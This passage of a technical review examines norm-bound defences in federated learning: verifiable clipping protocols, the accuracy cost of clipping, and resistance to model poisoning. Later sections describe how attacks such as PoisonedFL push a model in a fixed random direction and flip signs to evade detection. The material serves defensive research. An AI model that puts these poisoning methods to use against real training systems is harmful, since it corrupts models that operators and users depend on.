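A third approach has the clients check one another. *EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) has each client split its update and a proof into pieces and distribute them among the other clients. A few pieces reveal nothing about the update. The clients check their pieces of the proof and report to the server, which uses an error-correcting code to recover the correct result even if some of them lie. This works as long as fewer than a third of the clients are malicious, and it can enforce any rule that applies to one update at a time, such as a limit on its distance from a reference update.

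The table compares client overhead, with RoFL enforcing an L2 bound and ACORN an L∞ bound. In ACORN's test on a model of similar size, an L2 bound added about 5% to the cryptography time.

| System | Entries in the update | Client sends | Client computes for | Effect of an invalid update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoFL | 262,000 | 75 MB | 157 s, cloud machine | Can stop the round |
| ACORN-detect | 262,000 | 0.84 MB | 76 s, laptop | Stops the round |
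| EIFFeL, 100 clients | 10,000 | 132 MB | 11 s, cloud machine | Server removes it |

EIFFeL's overhead grows with the square of the number of clients if the malicious share stays the same. Bell and colleagues estimate that with 1,000 clients and updates of 262,000 entries, each client would have to send 240 gigabytes. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues limit the overhead by compressing updates to at most 10,000 numbers, which reduced accuracy by about 7% on a model with 273,000 parameters. EIFFeL is therefore an option for a few dozen organisations with small models, but impractical for phones.

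ACORN uses little enough bandwidth for phones, but its computation is slow. For about a million entries, the client's work took 296 seconds on the laptop, and a Pixel 6 Pro phone was on average three times slower. The time grows in proportion to the number of entries, so Gboard's smaller models, with 2.4 million parameters, would take a phone about 34 minutes per round. Google's 2020 Spanish model trained for 2,000 rounds in about three weeks, or 15 minutes per round. Adding 34 minutes to each round would extend training to nearly ten weeks. That is a long delay, though not an unreasonable one, because the phones would do this work while idle and charging.

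The last column of the table matters at least as much. ACORN-detect, the version that Bell and colleagues measured, can detect that a client has cheated but can't remove that client's contribution, so the server has to abandon the round. If 0.01% of phones are malicious, the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider a practical ceiling for model poisoning, 48% of rounds with 6,500 phones will include at least one malicious phone. By sending invalid proofs, those phones could stop nearly half of all rounds, which may be enough to keep the operator from training the model even though the attacker can no longer change it.

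A second version, ACORN-robust, identifies cheating clients and excludes their updates. It assumes that the server follows the protocol, and it needs extra exchanges between server and clients, whose number grows with the logarithm of the number of clients. Phones may drop out during any of these exchanges. *Armadillo*, a later system, gives a similar guarantee for L2 and L∞ bounds with a fixed number of exchanges.

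All these systems reject an update that fails the check, because nobody can see the update to clip it. Honest clients lose nothing, since they know the bound C, clip their own updates first, and then prove that the result is within it.

### Splitting the update between two servers

Proofs take much less computation if two servers run by different organisations share the work. A client splits each entry x of its update into a random number r and the remainder x − r, and sends one part to each server. Each part on its own looks random. Each server adds up the parts it receives from all clients, and adding the two totals gives the sum of the updates. Prio, the best-known system of this kind, also lets the servers check a proof about each client's numbers without seeing them. The updates stay private as long as the two servers don't collude.

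The difficulty is again the wraparound. Earlier Prio-style systems had the client split every entry into its binary digits and share each digit separately, which proves that the entries are small but increases the data at least sixteenfold. *PINE* (Rothblum, Omri and colleagues, 2023) avoids this.

Their servers first check that the update's squared length, calculated modulo a large number q, is at most C², where C is the bound. An update that passes either respects the bound or has a true squared length of at least q, which has wrapped around to a small value. In their main example, C is 2^15 and q is about 2^64, so an oversized update can pass only if its length is at least about 2^32, roughly 131,000 times the bound. A crude second test is enough to catch updates that large. The client and servers add up the update's entries with random weights of −1, 0 and 1. The sum is small for an update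 within the bound and probably large for one that has wrapped around. After enough repetitions, an oversized update has almost no chance of passing.

| Entries in the update | Extra data with PINE | Extra data with earlier exact checks |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 22% | over 1,500% |
| 100,000 | 3.18% | over 1,500% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.49% | over 1,500% |
| 10,000,000 | 0.13% | over 1,500% |

These percentages exclude the data needed to share the update itself, which is 8 megabytes for a million 64-bit entries. Among rival systems, Prio+ sends less data per update but requires a lot of cryptographic preparation between the servers, while ELSA avoids that preparation by having the client send more data.

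PINE also enforces the bound exactly. Rothblum and colleagues describe an earlier, lower-overhead protocol that might accept an update 50 times longer than the limit. If an operator set C = 2, a cheating client might then get an update of norm 100 accepted.

Whether operators can find an organisation to run a second server is disputed. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues call the arrangement unrealistic for federated learning, because the second organisation would have to do as much work as the first and would only do so if it wanted the model too. Their example is Meta and Google training a model together on their joint users. Companies told Lycklama and colleagues that they had struggled to set up such arrangements, even with an outside non-profit. The first argument seems too strong, since a company could pay someone to run the server. But users have to believe that whoever runs it is independent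 enough not to collude, and such an operator is harder to hire.

*WW-FL* (Marx, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) takes the idea further by having clients split their training data among several servers, which train the model without seeing the data. A malicious client can still supply bad data, but it never writes an update. In the prototype, one round of training a small digit classifier on ten clients' data took just under five minutes.

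### Clipping inside trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment makes the cryptographic proofs unnecessary. The phone checks which program the hardware is running, then encrypts its update so that only that program can read it. The program decrypts the update, measures its length, clips it, adds it to the total and releases only the total.

The program in the isolated hardware applies the ordinary clipping rule, so the check takes about as much computation as it would on an unprotected server, plus any overhead from the hardware. The program can also shorten long updates instead of rejecting them. Since it has access to individual updates, the operator could also have it calculate a median or trimmed mean, or set C from the true lengths rather than clients' reports. This removes one of norm-bounding's main advantages over other robust rules, which is that it works with secure aggregation.

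In return, users have to trust the hardware's manufacturer, and someone has to inspect the program. Anyone who breaks into the hardware can read the updates, whereas RoFL and ACORN would still protect them with cryptography. This weakness matters less for enforcing the bound, because the operator controls the data centre and has no reason to help clients cheat.

The program can also do the training, as in the design by Daly and colleagues. That design limits attackers to data poisoning, as WW-FL does. Google calls its work of this kind confidential federated computations.

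### Deployed systems and standards

According to Daly and colleagues, Google has used secure aggregation in production for Gboard and Android's text-selection feature, and its version handles models with millions of parameters and thousands of clients per round. The published Gboard algorithm includes no proof that clients have clipped their updates.

RoFL, ACORN, EIFFeL and PINE are research systems, and none appears to have reached production training. Companies that run federated learning are interested, though. ACORN comes mainly from Google, three of PINE's four authors worked at Apple, and two of EIFFeL's were at Meta. Trusted hardware is closer to use. Meta's production system already relies on it to hide individual updates, although Google's design was still a prototype in March 2025.

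The most relevant standards work builds on Prio. In 2023 Rothblum and colleagues reported that Prio's approach was in practical use and was the basis of a draft Internet Engineering Task Force standard for aggregation. The implementations proposed at that time could check a Euclidean norm, but they used the method that shares every binary digit, which increases the data sixteenfold. Marx and colleagues mention a World Wide Web Consortium group working towards web standards for federated learning in general.

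For now, an operator who needs the bound to hold against altered clients can simply give up secure aggregation and clip updates on the server. Users then have to trust the operator not to look at their individual updates.

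## What the bound costs in model accuracy

A norm bound can reduce accuracy in two ways. It shrinks long honest updates more than short ones, which biases the average, and it makes the average shorter, which slows learning. Operators who clip for differential privacy also add noise, which often reduces accuracy more than either of these effects, but operators who only want the defence can leave the noise out.

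In published experiments without added noise, the bound lowers accuracy by between zero and about seven percentage points. The drop is largest when clients' updates differ greatly in length. Accuracy can also fall mainly for a minority of clients while overall accuracy hardly changes.

### Bias from shrinking honest updates

Suppose a model has one parameter and ten honest clients. Nine send an update of 1 and the tenth sends 11, so the mean is (9 + 11)/10 = 2. If the bound C is 2, the server reduces the 11 to 2, and the mean falls to (9 + 2)/10 = 1.1, which is 45% less than the mean of the updates the clients sent.

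With one parameter, the operator could correct this by raising the server learning rate. With more parameters that may not work, because the tenth client's update may point in a different direction from the others. If nine clients send (1, 0) and the tenth sends (0, 11), clipping changes the average from (0.9, 1.1) to (0.9, 0.2). This rotates the average 38 degrees towards the majority's update, which no learning rate can undo. *Tackling Privacy Heterogeneity in Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2026) describes the same effect when clients clip locally, without knowing the overall gradient.

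If all ten updates had length 4, a bound of 2 would halve each one. The average would keep its direction, and doubling the server learning rate would restore its original length exactly. The bias therefore depends on how much the lengths differ, not just on how many updates the server clips. Clipping long updates that point the same way as the others also does little harm, because it only shortens the average.

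### Why longer training may not remove the bias

*Double Momentum and Error Feedback for Clipping with Fast Rates* (Islamov, Horváth and colleagues, 2025) repeats a simple example in which clipped training gets stuck. One client's loss is ½(x − 3)², lowest at x = 3, and the other's is ½(x + 3)², lowest at x = −3. Their average is lowest at x = 0. At x = 2 the gradients are −1 and 5, so ordinary training moves the model towards 0. Clipping with C = 1 changes them to −1 and 1, which cancel, so the model stays at 2. The same happens anywhere between −2 and 2, even with exact gradients and no added noise.

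Clipping in effect changes what training minimises. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Clipping for Federated Learning*, show that in one-parameter regression it replaces each client's squared error with a Huber loss, which grows with the square of the error up to a threshold and linearly beyond it. Past that threshold, a client's influence on the model stays constant as its error grows, which moves the result from the mean of the clients' optimal values towards their median.

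Clipping sometimes helps, because plain federated averaging can also miss the best compromise when clients take many local steps and each moves toward its own optimum. In an example with three clients whose best shared value is 0, Zhang and colleagues calculate that plain averaging settles at 1.44 and clipped averaging at 0.67. With a single local step, plain averaging reaches 0 and clipped averaging stops at 0.5. The benefit with many local steps may partly explain why clipping improved results on three of the six tasks that Andrew and colleagues tested without noise.

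### The convergence analysis

Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on how large the gradient remains, on average, over a training run. Let aᵢ be the fraction of client i's update that survives clipping, which is 1 for an update within the bound and C divided by the length for a longer one. The main term that clipping adds to the limit is

4G² × the average of ( |aᵢ − bᵢ| + |bᵢ − b| )

where G is the largest gradient that can occur, bᵢ is the surviving fraction of the client's expected update, and b is the mean of bᵢ over all clients. The difference between aᵢ and bᵢ comes from chance in which examples a client trains on, and it disappears if the client uses all its data at every step. The difference between bᵢ and b comes from differences between clients, and it remains.

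In the example with nine short updates and one long one, the surviving fraction is 1 for each short update and 2/11, or 0.18, for the long one. The average distance of these fractions from their mean is 0.15. When all ten updates have length 4, every fraction is 0.5 and the average distance is zero.

The theorem identifies the cause of the bias better than it predicts its size. An average distance of 0.15 gives a term of 0.59G², so the remaining squared gradient could be more than half its maximum. The proof also assumes that gradients never exceed G, and the simple convergence rate that Zhang and colleagues derive from the theorem holds only if C is large enough that clipping never happens. *First Provable Guarantees for Practical Private FL* (2025) criticises this line of work for using bounded gradients to avoid the problem, and states that federated averaging with clipping generally does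 not converge even without noise.

With error feedback, each client clips only the difference between its new gradient and what it has already sent, which can remove the bias. Islamov and colleagues prove that the basic version can fail when clients estimate gradients from random batches of data, and they fix this by adding momentum on both the clients and the server.

Error feedback seriously weakens the defence, though, because the server keeps adding up the clipped differences, so a client's contribution can grow by C in every round. After 100 rounds, a malicious client that always pushes in the same direction could contribute 100C/n to the average instead of C/n.

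### Measured losses without noise

To measure the effect of clipping alone, Zhang and colleagues trained without a bound and recorded the average update length. They then set C to half that length and trained again with the same learning rates and number of rounds.

AlexNet, an older image classifier, lost 0.19 percentage points of accuracy on handwritten digits when all clients had similar data. It lost 3.60 points when most of each client's images showed two of the ten digits. On the CIFAR10 photographs, it lost 4.83 points with similar data and 7.30 with dissimilar data. ResNet-18, a newer design, lost at most 1.55 points in the same four tests. Its clients' updates were closer to one another in length, so the results fit the theorem.

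An operator who retunes the learning rate would probably lose less accuracy. A bound at half the average update length roughly halves a typical update, and Zhang and colleagues did not raise the server learning rate to compensate, so their figures reflect both the bias from clipping and slower learning. When Andrew and colleagues retuned the rate, clipping only slightly worsened performance on the tasks it harmed. In the two comparisons of robust rules without attackers, the bound lowered accuracy by at most two points.

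### Slower learning

The average of clipped updates can't be longer than C, so without momentum the model moves at most η × C per round. If the finished model is at distance 100 from the starting point, then with η = 1 and C = 0.8 training takes at least 125 rounds. It will usually take many more, because clients' updates partly cancel out.

The operator can either raise η, which also raises the limit on how much attackers can change the model, or accept more training rounds. More rounds take longer and, under differential privacy, weaken the privacy guarantee, since each round reveals a little more about the participants.

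Clipping may slow training. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) trained a federated next-word model on Reddit posts. Without clipping or noise, it reached 18.3% accuracy after 1,000 epochs. With both, it took 2,000 epochs at C = 10 or 3,000 at C = 8 to reach similar accuracy. The noise probably caused some of that delay.

### Bias against noise under differential privacy

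Because the noise has a standard deviation of z × C, a smaller C means less noise as well as more bias. The ten clients with one parameter show how the two balance. For any C between 1 and 11, the clipped mean is too low by 1.1 − 0.1C, and the noise in the mean has a standard deviation of 0.1 × z × C. With z = 1, the typical error (the square root of bias squared plus noise squared) is:

| Clip norm | Bias | Noise | Typical error |
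|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 5.5 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.92 |

The best clip norm in this example is 11/(1 + z²). Without noise, it is 11, which clips no updates. It falls to 5.5 at z = 1 and 2.2 at z = 2, so the best bound is tighter when privacy is stronger.

*DP-LAC* (Mehmood, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern when fine-tuning a language model. The best starting clip norm for classifying film reviews fell from 10 at ε = 8 to 7 at the stricter ε = 4. For judging whether a sentence answers a question, it fell from 4 to 2. In *DP-FedLoRA* (2025), which also fine-tunes language models, the loss at ε = 15 rose as the clip norm increased from 0.1 to 1.0. Since 0.1 was the smallest value tested, an even smaller one might have done better.

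Tightening stops helping at the latest when the bound clips every update, because the average then shrinks as fast as the noise.

Using more clients per round reduces the noise but not the bias from clipping. The noise in the average is proportional to zC/n, where z is the noise multiplier, C is the bound and n is the number of clients per round, so an operator can keep the noise constant by increasing z and n in proportion. Xu and colleagues compared Gboard runs with 500 phones and z = 0.54 against runs with 6,500 phones and z = 7, which have almost the same noise. On more than three language tasks, the final models were about equally good, or slightly better with more phones. But even with a million clients, if a tenth of them sent a value of 11 and the rest sent 1, a bound of 2 would reduce the mean from 2 to 1.1.

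Zhang and colleagues measured both accuracy losses for several networks. They used 80 of 1,920 clients in each round and again set C to half the average length. The digits were spread unevenly across clients, while the photographs were spread evenly. Losses are in percentage points, and a negative figure is a gain.

| Task | Network | Parameters | Lost to clipping | Further loss to noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
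| Digits | Two-layer network | 159,000 | 1.84 | 0.29 |
| Digits | AlexNet | 3.3 million | 1.47 | 0.16 |
| Digits | MobileNetV2 | 2.3 million | 0.35 | 1.62 |
| Digits | ResNet-18 | 11.1 million | −0.15 | 3.76 |
| Photographs | Two-layer network | 616,000 | 7.39 | 0.90 |
| Photographs | AlexNet | 3.3 million | 4.83 | −0.18 |
| Photographs | ResNet-18 | 11.1 million | 0.53 | 5.15 |

The networks that lost the least accuracy from clipping lost the most from added noise. This held for ResNet-18 on digits even though it had a looser privacy guarantee (ε = 5) than the others (ε = 1.5). The server adds noise to every parameter, so larger models receive more in total. Depth may matter too, since MobileNetV2 has fewer parameters than AlexNet but 24 layers instead of 7. An operator who clips without adding noise can therefore worry less about choosing a large, modern network than an operator who needs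 differential privacy.

*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro, 2020) also reports a much larger drop in accuracy with full differential privacy than with a norm bound alone. A digit classifier scored around 90% with the bound and 78% with differential privacy at ε = 3. Both runs included one backdoor attacker per round, which alone lowered accuracy from 94% to 92%.

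### Fine-tuning language models

Recent work on larger models mostly measures clipping and noise together. Mehmood and colleagues fine-tuned TinyLlama, a language model with about a billion parameters, across 1,000 simulated clients. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. On film reviews, accuracy was 92.3% without differential privacy. With a fixed clip norm of 8, it was 84.6% at ε = 8, 63.9% at ε = 4 and 55.8% at ε = 2, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

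No run tested clipping without noise, but all three private runs used the same clip norm, so the drop from 84.6% to 55.8% must come almost entirely from noise. Clipping can account for at most about 8 points of lost accuracy. The paper's own method, which lowers the clip norm as the loss on public validation data falls, reached 67.7% at ε = 2.

The bound can also weaken one part of a model because another part has larger updates. Luque, López and Sant (2026), in *Component-Aware Differential Privacy for Federated Multilingual Speech-LLMs*, joined an audio encoder to TinyLlama and fine-tuned the combination on recordings from 316 speakers, each a separate client. With C = 1, the bound clipped the updates of more than 80% of clients throughout training. Updates to the language model's matrices had about ten times the norm of those to the encoder's, so they largely determined how much each client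 had to shrink its whole update. This left the encoder's part near the level of the noise.

Setting a separate limit for each layer in the usual way lowered accuracy below that of a single global limit. The usual method divides the limit according to the number of parameters, and the encoder holds 73% of the trainable ones, so the language model received too little. Luque and colleagues instead give the encoder a limit of √0.05 × C and the rest of the model √0.95 × C, which keeps the norm of the whole update within C. This brought accuracy back to about the level of a single global limit. An operator that adds no privacy noise has less reason to split the bound, because a global limit preserves the direction of each client's update.

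### Gboard's live tests

Xu and colleagues compared their new Gboard models with the models already on people's phones. The most relevant comparisons are in the four language markets where the earlier models were neural and did not use differential privacy. The picked rate is the share of suggested words that users tap, and accuracy is the share of predictions that match the word they finally enter.

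| Next-word model | Change in picked rate | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| US English | −0.39% | +0.11% |
| US English, with secure aggregation | −0.30% | +0.15% |
| Brazilian Portuguese | +0.18% | +0.29% |
| Indian English | +0.19% | +0.40% |
| Mexican Spanish | −0.15% | +0.29% |

The changes are small, with some gains and some losses, and the published table gives no margins of error. Zhang and colleagues, a different team from the one that did the clipping analysis, call the US English result an "almost neutral utility change" in Google's white paper of the same year.

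These results are good evidence that a keyboard model can work well with a norm bound and strong noise, at least with 6,500 phones per round. They do not isolate the effect of clipping. The new models were also pretrained on public web text, which saved about 1,000 rounds in one test and may have hidden a loss from clipping, noise or both. Much larger gains elsewhere, such as 12.49% in accuracy for German, are even less informative about clipping, because those models replaced simple n-gram models, which predict from counts of short word sequences.

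The live tests also average over everyone in a language market, so the model could have become much less accurate for a small group without visibly changing the result.

### Which clients lose most

Clients with unusual data are likely to lose more accuracy because the model fits their data badly, which makes their gradients larger, so the bound shrinks them more. *SoftAdaClip* (2025) summarises earlier work that measured this effect in centralised training, where clipping shrank the gradients of minority groups more and pulled the average towards the majority.

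Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested clipping and noise separately and together in a small experiment on handwritten digits. They reduced the number of training images of the digit 8 to 500, compared with about 6,000 for each other digit. Accuracy on the 8s was 97% with ordinary training, 93% with clipping alone, 93% with noise alone and 77% with both. Accuracy on the well-represented digit 2 was 99% with ordinary training and 98% with both. Clipping alone therefore reduced accuracy on the 8s somewhat, but most of the loss came from combining it with noise.

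The proposed explanation is that clipped gradients can still change parts of the model that the other classes don't use. A rare group's gradients are small but persistent, so the model eventually learns from them if no other gradients oppose them. Noise of about the same size as the clipped gradients can mask them. This suggests that a model trained with clipping but no noise will often learn rare words or dialects slowly rather than not at all. Where the majority's gradients do oppose the rare group's, as in the two-client example, the loss of accuracy can be permanent.

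The evidence on dialects is less direct. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a sentiment classifier on 60,000 tweets in standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English. Clipping and noise together reduced accuracy much more on the African-American English tweets. But they trained the model centrally, applying the bound to single tweets rather than to a client's whole update, and they didn't test clipping without noise.

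Their Reddit experiment used federated learning with 80,000 users, 100 per round. Differential privacy hardly changed overall accuracy, but the model did worse for users with vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words and better for those with extremely small ones. They suggest that simple texts produce small updates that agree with one another and aren't clipped, while complex texts produce larger ones. That can't be the whole explanation, because the model did about as well as before for users with the largest vocabularies.

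Clients with a lot of data often send updates with large norms. If the server weights all clients equally, clipping can leave someone who types 1,000 sentences with no more influence than someone who types 100. Losing influence doesn't necessarily give the heavy typist a worse model, because someone who writes like most other users still benefits from their updates. But a speaker of a rare dialect may have few similar users to rely on.

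An adaptive bound can make accuracy losses more unequal. As the model learns the majority's data, most updates shrink and C falls with them, so clients the model serves poorly, which still send large updates, are clipped more heavily. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) addresses this by limiting how far an adaptive clip norm can move. A minimum value for C is easy to add to the quantile method, but it also lets attackers send larger updates late in training.

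### Measuring the cost

An operator can measure the cost by training the same model with and without the bound. Both runs should start from the same weights and use the same clients in each round. The unbounded run belongs in a simulation or among trusted clients, because on real phones it would remove the protection. A sensible procedure is:

1. Train without a bound, after tuning the server learning rate.
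2. Train with the bound and the old learning rate, for the same number of rounds.
3. Train with the bound again, retuning the learning rate and continuing until accuracy stops improving.
4. If the real system will add noise, repeat the third run with noise.

The improvement from the second run to the third mostly measures the accuracy lost to slower learning. The remaining gap between the first run and the third estimates the bias, and the fourth run shows the further loss from noise. Each run needs several repetitions with different random seeds, because three repetitions of the film-review test in *DP-LAC* varied by many points.

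The operator should then calculate the cost separately for each group of clients. *Regulation Games for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2024) uses a simple measure that works here too:

cost for a group = its accuracy without the mechanism − its average accuracy with it

The difference between two groups' accuracy losses measures how unequally clipping affects them. Suppose clipping lowers accuracy by 0.2 points for 95% of users and by 2 points for the other 5%. The average loss is 0.29 points, but the smaller group loses ten times as much as the larger one.

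Keyboard users can usefully be grouped by language variety, vocabulary size or amount of text. A phone can often work out its own group and add its accuracy to a separate total for that group, which also works with secure aggregation if the groups are large enough. It can report the fraction of its update that remains after clipping in the same way. A group whose fraction stays well below everyone else's is the first place to look for a loss of accuracy.

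## How well the bound holds against attacks on overall accuracy

If malicious clients are as rare as Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for phones, a norm bound keeps the accuracy lost to untargeted poisoning below about one percentage point. If they make up about 5% of clients and push the model in the same direction for thousands of rounds, the model can end up no better than guessing even with the bound. An operator therefore has to estimate how many clients will be malicious, and researchers disagree about that.

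### Which attackers are realistic

Shejwalkar and colleagues sort attackers by what they control, what they know and whether they adapt during training. They regard only two kinds as practical. The first is a data poisoner who acts once, before training starts, and never sees the model in training. The second is a model poisoner who sees the current model whenever the server picks a phone the attacker has hacked, and who writes a new malicious update each time.

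Their upper limits on the share of compromised clients, 0.1% for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, come from published surveys and expert discussions, including a 2020 Google workshop. Earlier studies of untargeted attacks had typically assumed 20% to 50%. For an app with a billion installations, such as Gboard, 25% would mean 250 million compromised phones.

They back the ceilings with an argument about cost. An attacker could buy phones for about $25 each and break into them, rent a network of hacked phones, or hijack a popular app. The attacker would also have to evade antimalware software and attestation, and pay engineers to keep the malicious code working as the app changes. An attacker with that much access could make money more easily from stolen logins, advertising fraud or ransomware. An insider at the app's developer might reach a larger share of phones, but would probably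 be able to take over the server too, in which case no aggregation rule would help.

The argument is convincing for a billion phones, where 0.01% of the phones would cost $2.5 million in hardware alone, but it is weaker for smaller populations. Google's 2020 Spanish model trained on an estimated 4 million phones, so 0.01% would have been 400 phones, or $10,000. Shejwalkar and colleagues suggest that a rival company might want to lower a competitor's accuracy by a few points. Such a company could easily afford $10,000 for phones, although the engineers would cost far more.

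### Results when attackers are rare

The experiments covered three tasks, with data distributed unevenly across clients. The last column of the table is calculated from the others and gives the average number of malicious updates in a whole run if 0.01% of clients are malicious.

| Task | Clients | Clients per round | Rounds | Malicious updates at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters (FEMNIST) | 34,000 | 50 | 500 | 2.5 |
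| Photographs (CIFAR10) | 1,000 | 25 | 1,000 | 2.5 |
| Shopping records (Purchase) | 5,000 | 25 | 500 | 1.25 |

The data poisoners gave their training examples false labels. The model poisoners trained the model to increase its errors, then scaled the resulting update to exactly the clip norm C, which they knew.

With a norm bound and a realistic share of malicious clients, no attack lowered accuracy by more than one point on any of the three tasks. Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean did equally well. When 1% of clients were malicious, a hundred times the realistic maximum for model poisoning, accuracy still mostly fell by less than one point. Attacks on the norm bound became effective at 10%, but on handwritten characters, attacks lowered accuracy more with the trimmed mean than with the norm bound.

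Shejwalkar and colleagues also ran a much longer test, with 0.1% of clients sending malicious updates for 5,000 rounds. Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean were unaffected, while accuracy under the norm bound fell by a little under five points. That loss is modest, given that the share of malicious clients was ten times the ceiling for model poisoning. But it shows that small clipped updates can add up over time, a weakness the short runs did not reveal.

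The results look somewhat better than they are, for two reasons. The researchers scored each run by its highest accuracy in any round, so a model that peaked and then deteriorated would seem unharmed. Also, 0.01% of 1,000 clients is a tenth of a client, so the photograph experiment can't contain that share. The experiment with 34,000 clients, where the same share is three or four clients, is better evidence.

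The tests were harsher than reality in one respect, because each data poisoner held 20,000 to 50,000 false examples, while an average honest client had about 20 in the character task and 50 in the photograph task. With at most 1% of clients malicious, limiting poisoners to 1,000 times the average number of examples made the damage on these two tasks negligible, even with plain averaging. A cap on the number of examples per client is therefore a simple addition to a norm bound, if the operator can enforce it.

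### The undefended average

Shejwalkar and colleagues also claim that a plain average is highly robust in production, but their figures conflict. In the introduction, accuracy on handwritten characters falls from 83.4% to 81.4% under data poisoning and to 73.4% under model poisoning. In the results section, it starts at 82.3% and falls by about five points under data poisoning and two under model poisoning. They do not explain the difference, so the loss from model poisoning could be anywhere from two to ten points. The introduction also gives a loss of 9.0 points on shopping records and 3.7 on photographs. Few operators would call a model robust if three or four hacked phones among 34,000 might lower its accuracy by ten points.

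They attribute the plain average's resilience to random sampling. If 0.01% of clients are malicious and the server picks 50 per round, it picks a malicious one only about once every 200 rounds, and training proceeds normally in between.

But without a bound, a model poisoner needs to be selected for only one round. It can multiply its update by an enormous number (Shejwalkar and colleagues suggest 10^20), which makes the model useless and stops it from learning anything more. Because they score the model at its best round, their results for the plain average probably reflect how far training had got before the first malicious update arrived. An operator could restore an earlier copy of the model, but would first have to notice the damage and would then face the same risk again.

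Sampling also stops helping when rounds are large. With Gboard's 6,500 phones per round, a malicious phone would turn up in nearly half of all rounds, and the attack would usually break a plain average within the first few rounds. In simulations by Shejwalkar and colleagues, picking more clients per round also made model poisoning more damaging to the plain average, but it made no noticeable difference to the other aggregation rules.

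A norm bound keeps a malicious client from ruining the model in a single round. In a round of 50, one clipped update moves the model by at most C/50, assuming equal weights and a server learning rate of 1. Honest clients then have about 200 rounds to repair the damage before the next malicious update. In a round of 6,500, malicious updates arrive far more often, but each moves the model by at most C/6,500. In both cases, malicious updates move the model by at most 0.0001 × C per round on average. Most of the protection against model poisoning therefore comes from the bound, since sampling only delays the first malicious update.

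### PoisonedFL

The main challenge to this reassuring conclusion is an attack called PoisonedFL. In *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, Xie, Fang and Gong (2025) argue that earlier attacks failed against defences because their updates kept changing direction. Attackers recalculated the most harmful update in every round, so each update often undid the previous one. In a test on handwritten digits, one earlier attack flipped the signs of more than 35% of the entries in its update from each round to the next, and another flipped more than 40% late in training.

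Before a PoisonedFL attack starts, the attacker chooses a direction by drawing a random plus or minus sign for each model parameter. Every fake client then sends an update with those signs in every round. Choosing the direction requires no knowledge of the task, because almost any model stops working if it moves far enough in a random direction.

The attacker also adjusts the size of the entries in its updates so that defences that discard unusual updates will accept them. It uses the latest change in the model to estimate what honest updates look like, and shrinks its own updates if the model has not been moving in the chosen direction. The attacker does not need these adjustments against a norm bound. Xie and colleagues found that multiplying the updates by 100,000 and letting the server clip them worked about as well.

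Xie and colleagues simulated 1,200 genuine clients and 240 fake ones, with a tenth of all clients taking part in each round. One client in six was therefore malicious, though they report this as 20% fake clients because they count relative to the genuine ones. According to the supplement, they set the norm bound in each round to the average length of the honest updates and trained for 6,000 to 10,000 rounds. The table shows accuracy, converted from their error rates.

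| Task | Norm bound, no attack | Norm bound, PoisonedFL | Trimmed mean, PoisonedFL | Multi-Krum, PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 97.7% | 9.7% | 11.3% | 24.7% |
| Clothing photographs | 84.4% | 13.7% | 14.6% | 21.9% |
| Shopping records | 91.7% | 29.3% | 46.1% | 26.4% |
| Photographs (CIFAR10) | 65.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Handwritten characters | 73.8% | 4.5% | 24.8% | 4.8% |

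Random guessing is 10% accurate on the digits and on both sets of photographs, so the norm bound offered practically no protection on those tasks. The more elaborate rules did little better, so an operator who expects this many attackers can't solve the problem by switching to a trimmed mean or Multi-Krum.

The older attacks in the same experiment show how much the constant direction matters. On digits, the norm-bounded model kept at least 93% accuracy against five of them, even though they had access to every honest client's update. On CIFAR10, an older attack called MPAF did as much damage as PoisonedFL. MPAF pulls the model towards one fixed random model, so its direction is also fairly steady.

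### How far a given share of attackers can push

Xie and colleagues and Shejwalkar and colleagues used very different attacker shares, and the basic formula for a norm bound explains much of the gap between their results. If a fraction f of the clients is malicious, they can move the model by at most f × C per round on average. Over 6,000 rounds in a constant direction, that adds up to 6,000 × f × C:

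| Malicious share of all clients | Largest total push | Source of the share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.6 × C | Ceiling for model poisoning in Shejwalkar and colleagues |
| 0.1% | 6 × C | Their long test, which ran for 5,000 rounds |
| 1% | 60 × C | Losses still mostly under one point in their short runs |
| 4.8% | 286 × C | Already enough to break the bound, in Xie and colleagues |
| 16.7% | 1,000 × C | Main experiments of Xie and colleagues |

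If C is set to the average length of an honest update, model poisoners at the 0.01% ceiling could move the model by less than the length of one ordinary update over the whole run. The attackers in the PoisonedFL experiments could move it a thousand times that length. These are upper limits, because honest clients' updates counteract the attack once the model gets worse on their data.

The results therefore don't contradict each other. Xie and colleagues varied the number of fake clients on CIFAR10 from 1% to 20% of the number of genuine ones and found that 5% was enough to break the norm bound. They did not test the shares that Shejwalkar and colleagues call realistic, and Shejwalkar and colleagues did not test an attack with a fixed direction. The effect is uncertain between roughly 0.1% and 5%, where a patient attacker might do noticeably more damage than the 2021 experiments suggest. An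 operator can easily test this range in simulation, since the attack needs no data, but the simulation should run for as many rounds as the real training.

Picking fewer clients per round doesn't help. Xie and colleagues varied the proportion of clients in each round from 1% to 100% on the clothing photographs and saw almost no effect on the attack. This fits the formula, in which the number of clients per round cancels out.

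Defences designed against PoisonedFL had limited success. Xie and colleagues tried shrinking the model's total movement since the start of training, but accuracy stayed low because the direction was still wrong. They also tried to detect clients whose updates always have the same signs. The attacker escaped detection by flipping about 8% of the signs at random in each round, and still ruined the model. This detection also requires the server to recognise the same client over many rounds, which doesn't suit systems where phones take part anonymously.

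### Fake clients and hacked phones

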